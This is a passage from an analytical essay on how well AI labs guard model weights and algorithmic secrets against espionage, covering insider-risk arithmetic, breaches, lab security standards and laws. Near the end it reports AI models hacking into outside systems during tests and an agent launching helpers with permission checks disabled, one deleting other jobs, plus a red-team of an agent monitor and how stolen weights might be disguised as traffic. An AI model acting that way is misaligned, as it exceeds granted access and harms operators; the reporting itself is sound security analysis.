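The difference in size between weights and secrets determines which defences can work. If a lab capped the data leaving its servers at a hundredth of the thief's rate, the weights would take more than eight years to get out, but a one-kilobyte secret would take about an eighth of a second. A cap therefore does nothing to protect secrets, and a thief could also memorise the 160 words and walk out. Even for weights, RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful, while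 others thought them ineffective and harmful to ordinary customers.

A kilobyte is only a rough unit for ideas. Nobody can reliably rank a month's research by usefulness until later, and the right 160 words may be of little use to a rival who lacks the skill to apply them. But even if a useful theft took a thousand times as much text, that text would still be two million times smaller than the weights.

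### How many people can know a secret

Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to its latest secrets in 2024, and expected about 2,000 to have it in 2026. In the scenario, the company cuts the number to 200 and then 100 during 2027, as AI takes over most of the research. Dean assumes that 0.5 per cent of these people are passing information to China at the start, rising to 1 per cent in 2026. Both rates are guesses based on the number of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important staff.

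If each of *n* people independently has the same chance *r* of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to Dean's numbers and to a group of 36, which is a fair reading of Aschenbrenner's claim that only "dozens" need the details of any one breakthrough.

| People with access | Expected number compromised at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 1% |
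|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 63% |
| 36 | 0.18 | 17% | 30% |

Aschenbrenner's smaller circle greatly reduces the risk, but 17 per cent is still too high for Dean's 95 per cent standard if one compromised person can give the secret away. To meet that standard, a lab could tell at most ten people at the lower rate and five at the higher. Some experts RAND consulted in 2024 wanted to limit access to weights to the low tens of people, but others called that unnecessary or unworkable. A lab can let hundreds of people use a model without letting them copy its weights, but it has no comparable way to let an engineer apply a technique without learning it.

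The result depends heavily on the rate, and one wartime project is weak evidence for it. The Manhattan Project had military security, so a company with weaker checks might have a higher rate. But China may not yet be trying as hard to place spies in AI labs as the Soviet Union did at Los Alamos. If good vetting cut the rate to 0.05 per cent, a lab could share a secret with about 100 people and still meet the standard. However, a spy agency can more easily study and approach each member of a small group, so the rate may rise as the group shrinks.

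Compartments mostly reduce how much the lab loses. If a lab has 360 researchers who all know its ten secrets, at the 0.5 per cent rate there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one is a spy who could pass on all ten. If each secret belongs to a separate group of 36, the chance of a spy somewhere in the lab is the same, but on average fewer than two secrets are exposed. This serves Aschenbrenner's purpose only if the most important secret is not among them, since the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced came mostly from two ideas.

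Dean thought that even a group of 200 closely watched employees would probably include a spy or someone being coerced, which would make the highest level of protection for secrets "almost impossible". The scenario reaches that level only in 2028, after the company has cut the group to 100, moved its researchers and handed much of the surveillance to superhuman AI.

### The comparison with trading firms

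Aschenbrenner cited the trading firm Jane Street as an example of a company that keeps small, valuable secrets. Two months before *Situational Awareness* came out, Jane Street had sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund group Millennium, for stealing a strategy for trading options in India. The traders had signed confidentiality agreements. Jane Street alleged in its amended complaint that a new participant began placing orders that mirrored the strategy immediately after one of the traders started at Millennium. The defendants denied that there was any secret to steal, and the judge was also sceptical, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jane Street Avoids Disclosing Secrets to Millennium in Dispute*. Jane Street claimed it had lost more than $150 million in profits. Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024) reported that one of the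 traders called that impossible and said the pair had earned Millennium about $4 million. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the parties agreed to settle that December on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the traders had taken a secret.

If Jane Street's account is right, two employees left the firm Aschenbrenner held up as a model with a billion-dollar idea in their heads, but if the traders were right, the strategy was less secret than the firm believed. Aschenbrenner's comparison can still hold, since a firm can lose one strategy and keep the rest secret, but the case shows the same weakness that RAND found in AI labs. It also shows that secretive firms do not always use every protection available, because Jane Street had chosen not to bind its traders with non-compete agreements, according to The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible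 Assets*.

A trading firm also has two advantages over an AI lab. It may discover a theft within weeks, because it can see its profits fall and a stranger's orders appear in the market, whereas a lab cannot look inside a competitor's training run. And it can sue a rival in New York, while a Chinese intelligence agency has little to fear from a civil lawsuit.

The comparison therefore works best for theft by competitors and criminals, who belong to OC3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab could reach ISL3 and remain a recognisable company, since defence contractors already work under similar rules. That supports Aschenbrenner's view that private firms could handle everyday economic espionage. But a standard operation by an intelligence agency is OC4. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo, two of the researchers behind the 2024 framework, say SL3 is broadly enough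 against non-state attackers but a lab would need SL5 against China. Protecting insights at ISL4 or ISL5 would change how researchers travel, talk and combine ideas, and some of the measures might need government help and years of preparation. Aschenbrenner thought labs had some time before they needed such measures because China had not yet made AGI a top priority, so his claim that the secrets are defensible depends partly on how hard China is trying to steal them.

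However, secrets are valuable for only a limited time, so ISL3 could be worth having even against a state if it delayed a theft for most of that time. It would help much less once an insider was in place.

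## How well the labs were protected in 2024

Aschenbrenner's third premise was that the labs could not stop ordinary industrial espionage, let alone the Chinese state. Others claimed that China had already infiltrated them. People who know a lab's defences can judge whether it could have resisted an attack, but establishing whether China got in requires evidence of what its agents did, which they would have tried to hide.

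### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The public learned of this only in July 2024, from a New York Times article that also appeared in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The Times relied on two anonymous people familiar with the incident, who said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so by their account no model weights were stolen.

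Executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the FBI, and they decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the breach a threat to national security, because they thought the hacker was acting privately and they knew of no link to a foreign state.

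It is unclear why the executives believed the thief was a private individual, and if they were wrong, the thief may have been working for a government. Their belief would not have been very reassuring even if true. A private thief can sell a training method to a state or a company. A lone hacker also falls into one of the two weakest classes on RAND's scale of attackers, with a budget of at most $10,000, so someone with few resources would have taken algorithmic secrets from the best-known AI company in the world.

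Some people at the labs did not think a theft would matter much in 2024. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that June that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful if someone else owned the company's latest technology. That is a reasonable view of the danger from misuse of a 2024 model, but Aschenbrenner worried about how much stolen ideas would help a rival build the next one.

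### The memo and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner described his time at OpenAI in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on the same day as his essays. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its weights or key algorithmic secrets. The colleagues and managers who read it mostly told him it was helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders made it clear to him that they were unhappy. By his account, the human resources department gave him an official warning, and someone there told him that it was racist to worry about CCP espionage.

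OpenAI dismissed him the following spring. It accused him of leaking a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider that a secret, because OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for its work on controlling superhuman AI. By his account, the company also objected to his policy discussions with outsiders and accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation. But he said it told him explicitly that it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of his earlier warning over the memo.

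Transformer covered his account that week in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, and OpenAI did not respond. In July its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. He and OpenAI disagree about why he lost his job, and each has a reputation to protect.

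The dates are also confusing. The Times placed the memo after the break-in of early 2023, suggesting that the break-in had prompted it. But Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with that break-in and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. The version of the article in The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), omits that sentence. Aschenbrenner said the incident he described happened a few weeks after the memo, when he was already an employee. According to a correction to the interview transcript, an earlier link there had pointed to the wrong incident. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had a second serious incident in 2023, about which Aschenbrenner gave no details.

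The quarrel over his dismissal reveals little about how well OpenAI was protected. The memo is better evidence, because he wrote it before he had an essay to publicise or a fund to raise money for. But he was not a security specialist, and Bourgeois specifically rejected his account of the company's security, though she did not claim in that statement that OpenAI could keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

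### Was Google DeepMind at "level 0"?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggested that Google DeepMind might have the best security of any lab, but wrote that it admitted "to being at level 0", with only the most basic measures. He was referring to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a plan for handling dangerous capabilities in future models. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) had announced its release less than three weeks earlier, on 17 May 2024, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The plan has five levels of protection for model weights, and the company gave rough RAND equivalents for all but the lowest.

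| Level | DeepMind's name for it | Typical measures | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Status quo | Multi-factor login, basic access control, red-team tests (staged attacks) | None given |
| 1 | Controlled access | Locked-down storage for weights, development models kept apart from those in use | SL3 |
| 2 | Lockdown of unilateral access | Outside the core research team, nobody can reach the weights alone without a business need | SL3 to SL4 |
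| 3 | High-trust developer environments | Access only from tamper-resistant workstations that log activity | SL4 |
| 4 | Advanced protection | In general no person can reach the weights, even with a colleague's approval | SL5 |

Aschenbrenner presented level 0 as DeepMind's own admission, but the company did not write in the framework that it was at that level. He inferred it from the label "Status quo", which could refer to DeepMind's own position or to the industry norm, since the entry beside it reads "Industry standard development and enterprise controls". His inference is reasonable, because the first reading is more natural in a company's plan for itself. A forum post from the same month, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, interprets the label the same way, with some surprise, because its author had assumed that Google was already at level 2 or 3. When Google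 DeepMind (2025) revised the framework the next February, it wrote that some of its practices might exceed the levels it was recommending, but that doesn't settle where it stood in May 2024.

Level 0 would also be less alarming than it sounds, because DeepMind matched its level 1 to RAND's SL3. A company at level 0 could therefore have had anything up to SL2, which is meant to stop a competent professional hacker looking for easy targets. The scale covers only weights, so it doesn't measure how well DeepMind protected its algorithmic secrets, the subject of Aschenbrenner's most urgent warning.

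In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) gave about the same estimate, an "informed guess" that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish was a former member of Anthropic's security team, which had only two people in 2022, both part-time, and had grown to a few dozen by the time of the talk. A lab in that range would be fairly safe from opportunists but not from a well-organised criminal group, and it would have little chance against a state that made attacking it a priority.

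Larger companies had trouble stopping much weaker opponents. Ladish described how Lapsus$, a hacking group made up largely of teenagers, stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees from the chip designer Nvidia in 2022. The group got in by deceiving people and needed no advanced tools. It also took source code from Microsoft. At Google, according to prosecutors, an engineer got files past the company's monitoring by pasting them into a notes app.

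All of this supports Aschenbrenner's claim that the labs could not resist a state. It gives less support to his claim that they were vulnerable to everyday industrial espionage, because the best-documented attempt of 2024 seems to have failed.

### The phishing campaign of May 2024

In May 2024 a group that security researchers call SweetSpecter emailed OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file named "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened it would have seen a document listing error messages, while a hidden program would have let the attackers control the computer, take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), published that October, describes the group as a suspected China-based adversary, an attribution the company took from an outside source it considered credible.

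The security firm Proofpoint had described what is evidently the same campaign, with the same attachment name, in its *Security Brief*, so the two accounts should count as one attempt. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. It thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, partly because they asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel".

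The link to the Chinese state is weaker than the link to China. The hidden program was a variant of a tool that Chinese-speaking hackers commonly use, and its files contained traces of Chinese. Proofpoint had no other evidence to strengthen the attribution and could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. It pointed out that on 8 May Reuters had reported American plans to restrict China's access to AI. But Proofpoint first saw the malicious attachment that same day, so the attackers had probably prepared it before the report. China's government has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Group Tried to Phish Its Employees*, 2024).

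OpenAI reported that its existing filters had stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. It did not separately report what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts, which company filters do not normally cover. OpenAI learned of the campaign from another organisation's security team, and without that tip it might not have recognised that someone was targeting its staff.

At least one China-linked group wanted information from inside OpenAI a month before Aschenbrenner published. Proofpoint judged the malware and methods in its campaign technically unsophisticated, so the campaign is poor evidence of how OpenAI would have fared against a stronger opponent.

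### Gladstone's interviews

*America's Superintelligence Project* makes the fullest case that Chinese espionage had already succeeded. In it, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI call all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". They spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former state hackers. Nearly all the interviewees are anonymous, and their accounts vary greatly in value as evidence.

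| Claim | Who made it | What it would establish if true |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw could have given access to OpenAI's most valuable model, and another would have let any employee copy its weights out unnoticed. Managers left both unfixed for months. | A former OpenAI researcher | Weak defences |
| States were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. | Lab insiders, in an investigation that ended in early 2024 | Repeated theft of weights |
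| China obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. | A former senior intelligence official | Theft or leakage of ideas |
| All the labs are almost certainly severely penetrated. | A former defence official with counterintelligence experience | Nothing by itself, since it is an expert's opinion |
| One lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably taking everything. | A researcher, repeating a joke among colleagues | Staff suspicion |

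The claim about Google matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument because it concerns a past event that an intelligence official could have been in a position to know about. But the Harrises gave no date or subject for the research and did not explain how the official knew. Their claim about stolen weights named no model or state. A lab insider would normally know of such thefts only if the lab had detected them, and if it had, it is odd that no details have emerged. Parts of the report are blacked out, so the Harrises may have had better evidence than they published.

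As public examples, they cited the phishing of OpenAI's staff, the case of the Google engineer, and the theft by Chinese state-backed hackers of a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave access to customers' data in its cloud. They did not mention that OpenAI had reported that the phishing failed, and they named a different hacking group than OpenAI did. The Microsoft theft is good evidence of what Chinese hackers can do to a large American technology company, but it does not show that they got into a lab's research systems.

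The Harrises present their most sweeping conclusion as an inference. They wrote that "we should assume" the Chinese government knew every algorithmic secret of every American lab and had shared them with its leading AI companies, since the secrets "clearly aren't hard for them to steal". They concede in a footnote that they had no specific information about which companies had received them. This makes sense as a rule for planning defences, because a lab loses more by wrongly assuming it is safe than by wrongly assuming a spy is present. But the rule doesn't establish that the theft or sharing happened, so it can't support the words "almost certainly".

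### From easy to steal to stolen

Labs were so poorly defended in 2024 that an attacker who kept trying would probably have succeeded, so most of the uncertainty about whether China penetrated one is about whether it seriously tried. Aschenbrenner believed that AGI was not yet a top priority for China. If he was right, Chinese intelligence may have been busy elsewhere in 2023, or interested in AI but focused on chips or military uses.

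The claim that *all* the labs were penetrated needs more evidence than the claim that any particular one was. If there were five labs and China had an independent 80 per cent chance of having got into each, there would be only a 33 per cent chance that it had got into all five. To be 95 per cent confident about all five, the chance for each would have to be 99 per cent. The chances are not really independent, since a country that targets one lab will probably target the others, but the claim about all of them still needs more evidence.

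The lack of a publicly confirmed case is only weak evidence that the labs were not penetrated. Ladish argued that most state attacks are never detected, citing leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency, where most of the names do not appear among publicly known victims. Suppose a successful penetration had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public within the period. Someone who initially put the chance of penetration at 50 per cent should then lower it only to 47 per cent if no case became public. Even if half of all penetrations became public, the estimate would still be 33 per cent. Because the silence lowers the estimate, anyone who is still 95 per cent sure must have been more than 95 per cent sure beforehand, and should be able to explain why.

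China's record elsewhere is the best reason to think AI labs were vulnerable in 2024. Chinese state hackers stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose designs and other intellectual property Ladish valued at more than $50 billion. They did this partly by breaking into less secure contractors and then moving on to better-protected companies. They also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including people's answers on security clearance applications. China could identify some CIA officers by looking for supposed diplomats who were missing from those records. The US government had strong reasons to protect both targets. AI labs had valuable secrets, weaker defences and a long list of outside software suppliers.

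These cases are not a random sample, however. People remember the thefts that worked, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many companies China ignored or failed to enter. Given this record, China probably tried to get into at least some labs and plausibly succeeded, but the record cannot show what any intruders obtained.

Breaches also vary in how much they expose and how long they last. The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 read research discussions but didn't reach its models. An intruder might take one set of messages and then lose access, recruit an employee who reports for years, or copy all of a lab's research and code every night, as Andreessen assumed. Labs in 2024 had few internal barriers, so even limited access could have exposed a great deal. But only continuing access would have given China the steady supply of new methods needed for a lasting advantage. The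 public evidence for such access consists of anonymous testimony and inference.

The strongest version of the claim, that Chinese companies had every American secret by April 2025, can be tested. If it is true, they should have been able to use important new methods almost as soon as American labs did, allowing for the time needed to build them in. Long delays in adopting methods they had the chips and skill to use would count against it. Short delays would be harder to interpret, because Chinese companies could have developed the methods independently. The Harrises themselves credit DeepSeek with three new techniques that together raised its computing efficiency more than tenfold.

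## What the labs have changed since 2024

American labs tightened their security after 2024, but some have published much more about it than others. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's changes comes from one newspaper report, while Anthropic has published its security standard, its plans and an account of some of its failures. A lab that discloses its weaknesses can look worse than one that doesn't, so the public record is a poor way to rank the labs' security.

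### OpenAI closes its projects

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people close to OpenAI, that the company had overhauled its security. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces the start of that report, dates the first changes to 2024. OpenAI sped up the overhaul after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. It vetted staff more closely and restricted who could see sensitive information.

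OpenAI's main change was a practice that employees called "information tenting". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* reports that people can work only on projects they are cleared for. Those developing o1, the company's first reasoning model, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that OpenAI separated code and data in the same way, put fingerprint scanners on sensitive labs and cut parts of its infrastructure off from outside networks. Its other systems cannot connect to the internet without approval, a rule that Design & Reuse links to protecting model weights. Futurism reports that the company also increased physical security at its data centres.

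The tent around o1 matters most for Aschenbrenner's argument. Reinforcement learning was his leading candidate for the breakthrough that China would steal, and o1 was the first product built on it at scale. So OpenAI tried to guard the kind of secret he had in mind. The reports don't give the number of people inside the tent, which largely determines how well it could have worked.

OpenAI said that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and that no particular incident had prompted them. It had accused DeepSeek of copying a model through its answers, which restricting what research teams can share with each other does not prevent. OpenAI also reported in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that it had funded 28 outside research projects on AI and cybersecurity. That work is useful, but it is not evidence about OpenAI's own defences.

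### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of rules than it had applied to earlier models. It adopted these rules as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls and reports that 5.2 per cent of employees do security or related work.

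An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software. Engineers must cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code, and some changes need extra reviewers. The company also plants decoys in its systems to catch intruders.

Most of these controls are common at security-conscious companies. The exception is a limit on how much data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief who has taken over everything else must either send them quickly and set off an alarm or send them slowly and give the lab time to notice. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and published no figures, but it expected the limits eventually to be low enough to make it very hard to steal the weights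 undetected. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect other problems.

Such a limit is harder to apply to servers that handle customer requests. A group of servers that sends out a billion replies a day, each of 4 kilobytes, sends 4 terabytes. A thief who disguised stolen data as replies could remove 2 terabytes of weights in 50 days by adding only 1 per cent to that traffic, and a cap on volume would be unlikely to catch it. Anthropic has since built a prototype that may help by checking whether outgoing text came from a particular set of weights. If the check covered all of the traffic, disguised data would fail it. The company now also signs the text that passes between its internal systems, and by October 2026 this had caught one harmless fault.

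### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

ASL-3 is meant to protect against activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted attacks. Anthropic excluded states that target it specifically, along with about ten other groups that have comparable resources.

Anthropic also excluded some of its own staff from the threats ASL-3 is meant to stop. Until May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. The policy counts insiders as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can ask for temporary access. A disgruntled researcher could therefore qualify without any special skill. RAND puts disgruntled researchers in OC3, the class of attackers that SL3 should stop,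 so ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 on this point despite the matching number. The two-person rule would still hinder such a researcher, but Anthropic does not claim that it would be enough.

These exclusions follow from the purpose of the standard. Anthropic wanted to keep people with basic technical training from using a stolen model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It left out determined states because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That may be correct for weapons, but Aschenbrenner was worried about losing a national lead in AI. A Chinese lab that stole Claude Opus 4 would have gained a strong model to use and study, even if the model did not help a weapons programme.

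Anthropic kept the same limits in its risk report of August 2026. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. Its statement about itself is more credible than its statement about its rivals, because it cannot see inside other companies and has nothing obvious to gain from admitting its own weakness.

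Anthropic also expected the problem to get harder. It is renting computing power from more suppliers, some with weaker security than others, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defenses. As labs close off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers' identities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. The report lists ten controls on the weights, but Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them.

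### Plans for stopping a state

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation alone. It argues that if careful developers paused to improve their defences while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, a problem Aschenbrenner had also described.

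Anthropic has set public goals and grades itself on them. By July 2027 it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements to its internal security. However, it also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but if the earliest date proves right and the security work finishes on schedule, the most valuable weights yet made will be incompletely protected for several months, which is close to Aschenbrenner's worst case.

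Labs have made slow progress towards the isolated data centres he wanted them to start on at once. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed a project to test isolated working so that it could concentrate on ordinary improvements. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and measured how much they slowed people down, but it had not given physical security the same attention. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

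OpenAI's best-known measures of 2026 were meant to contain its own models rather than to prevent theft. After its models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments and monitored every use of its Astra model as an agent, according to a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The monitoring might also reveal an intruder or a dishonest employee using the model to search for secrets, but OpenAI did not name any class of thief that it would stop.

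The other large American developers have made shorter statements. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its own five levels of protection with RAND's and recommended a level for each dangerous capability, rising to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It addressed these recommendations to the whole field, arguing that one lab's security is worth less if the others do not match it. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promises enough security to keep "critical model information" from a motivated non-state thief. That wording is broad enough to include algorithmic secrets, but the promise does not cover theft by states. In its February 2025 framework, Meta says it will restrict access to models that cross its risk thresholds. It promises to protect the most dangerous ones against theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta was then publishing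 the weights of its main models, so it had less reason than the others to fear their theft.

### Do the new measures protect secrets?

Most of the labs' formal security promises concern weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to prevent "stealing model weights", and the company's 2025 report on it mentions other intellectual property only briefly, as part of a wider security programme. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 were broader. They described a system of clearances and compartments that would restrict access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (hyperparameters are the settings a lab chooses before training). They also included monitoring access to other valuable intellectual property and searching the company's premises for listening devices. It is unclear how much of this Anthropic carried out.

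The measures themselves are less one-sided than the promises:

| Measure | Lab and status | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the volume of outgoing data | Anthropic, in use | Weights |
| Second person's approval for access to weights | Anthropic, in use | Weights |
| No internet connection without approval | OpenAI, reported | Both, but not against a person's memory |
| Only approved software on laptops | Anthropic, in use | Both |
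| Fingerprint checks and staff vetting | OpenAI, reported | Both |
| Project clearances ("tenting") | OpenAI, reported | Mainly secrets |
| Restricted access to training techniques | Anthropic, planned in 2024 | Secrets |
| Searches for listening devices | Anthropic, planned in 2024 | Mainly secrets |
| Central records of all critical development work, searched by AI | Anthropic, due January 2027 | Both |

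Of the ten controls in Anthropic's 2026 report, only the data limit and the two-person rule are specific to weights. The other eight, such as hardware keys and divided networks, would also make it harder for a hacker to steal research files. They would do little to prevent theft by an employee who already has permission to read the files, or leaks by one who talks too freely.

Labs probably emphasize weights for two reasons. They wrote these policies to prevent catastrophic misuse, and someone who wants to misuse a model needs the model itself more than the algorithmic secrets behind it. Labs also have a strong commercial reason to protect those secrets, so they may be protecting them without a public promise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already have the basic measures for protecting secrets. As an example of a reasonable choice, they describe a lab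 that aims for level 4 on weights but only level 2 on secrets, because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. Aschenbrenner had argued that labs should put secrets first.

### What got out in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its training data had used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which it had kept from general release because of the model's hacking ability. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the company's account, the contractors could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks but did not get its weights or any customer data. Anthropic responded quickly, cutting off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the two-week delay before that suggests it was poor at detecting intruders.

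The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are especially valuable targets because a thief could use them for hacking, for research or to train smaller models. In this case, labelling contractors gained access to one without an intelligence agency's resources.

The contractors were among about 50,000 people who had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms and whom outside vendors had vetted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's finding that many of these vendors could not screen out even the less capable of the would-be weapon makers Anthropic worries about. Such weak screening would hardly have stopped a foreign agent. In 2025 Anthropic had required outside partners to match its own controls, including those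 against insiders, but that rule either did not cover labelling firms or did not work.

Some information got out by accident. In March 2026 a data leak revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model called Claude Mythos, as FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Safety Breaches Discovered as Anthropic's New 'Claude Mythos' Model Leaks* recounts. Competitors learned that a more capable model existed, but not how to build one. At the end of the month Anthropic mistakenly included the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a public software package. Withdrawing the package could not remove the copies people had already made. The code contained no weights or training methods, but it showed how Anthropic directs a finished model through a long task, which falls within RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight. Anyone, including Chinese developers, could read it without spying.

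Other cases exposed less, or remain allegations. A hacker who breached the analytics company Mixpanel in November 2025 took the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers, but no research. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. If the accusation is true, xAI suffered a loss that a limit on outgoing data cannot prevent, though to an American rival.

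Some of the failures of 2026 involved no thief but still revealed weaknesses that a thief could use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured, and data can leave through the same kind of connection. Anthropic has since set conditions that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

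In another incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI and noticed only because of the deletion. If the helper had quietly copied files instead, Anthropic might not have noticed. Its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

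### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security and does not specify what kind of attacker developers must defend against. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company would not have to report under that provision that a foreign agency had quietly copied its model. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its main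 safety policy.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A non-binding recital mentions algorithms alongside weights as things to secure. Companies can sign the code of practice of July 2025 to help show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including outside non-state attackers, insiders and any others it expects. For a leading American lab, those others could well include China. The code's detailed measures, such as background checks, mostly concern unreleased weights. So neither the Californian nor the European rules require a lab to keep its algorithmic secrets from a foreign state.

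### How the forecast held up

In April 2025 Dean predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay at level 2 for weights until 2026, while Google might already be at level 3. He thought weak protection against insiders was keeping OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, since he assumed that about 1,000 of their employees could interact with the weights in their daily work. But he said the main challenge in reaching level 3 was restricting the fast internet connections out of data centres, and he expected companies to have a strong reason to do this only in 2026.

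Anthropic began restricting outgoing data in May 2025, earlier than Dean expected, and it may have reached his level 3 against outside criminals ahead of his schedule. But level 3 also requires a 95 per cent chance of stopping insiders, and that same month Anthropic said its protections did not cover insiders with access to the weights. By the company's own account, then, Dean was right that insiders would hold the labs back. OpenAI has not published enough for a similar judgement.

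He thought American labs were unlikely to protect their secrets well enough through 2026 to stop even an attacker with $1 million. For example, he suggested that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal them. OpenAI's fingerprint scanners and project clearances are aimed at that kind of weakness, so at least one lab changed more than he expected, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it changed enough.

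Independent checks have been narrow. Anthropic reports that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early design for ASL-3, and it holds several standard security certificates. In early 2026 a member of METR spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehavior, and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. The exercise did not test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a training method.

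## Prosecutions: when taking AI secrets is espionage

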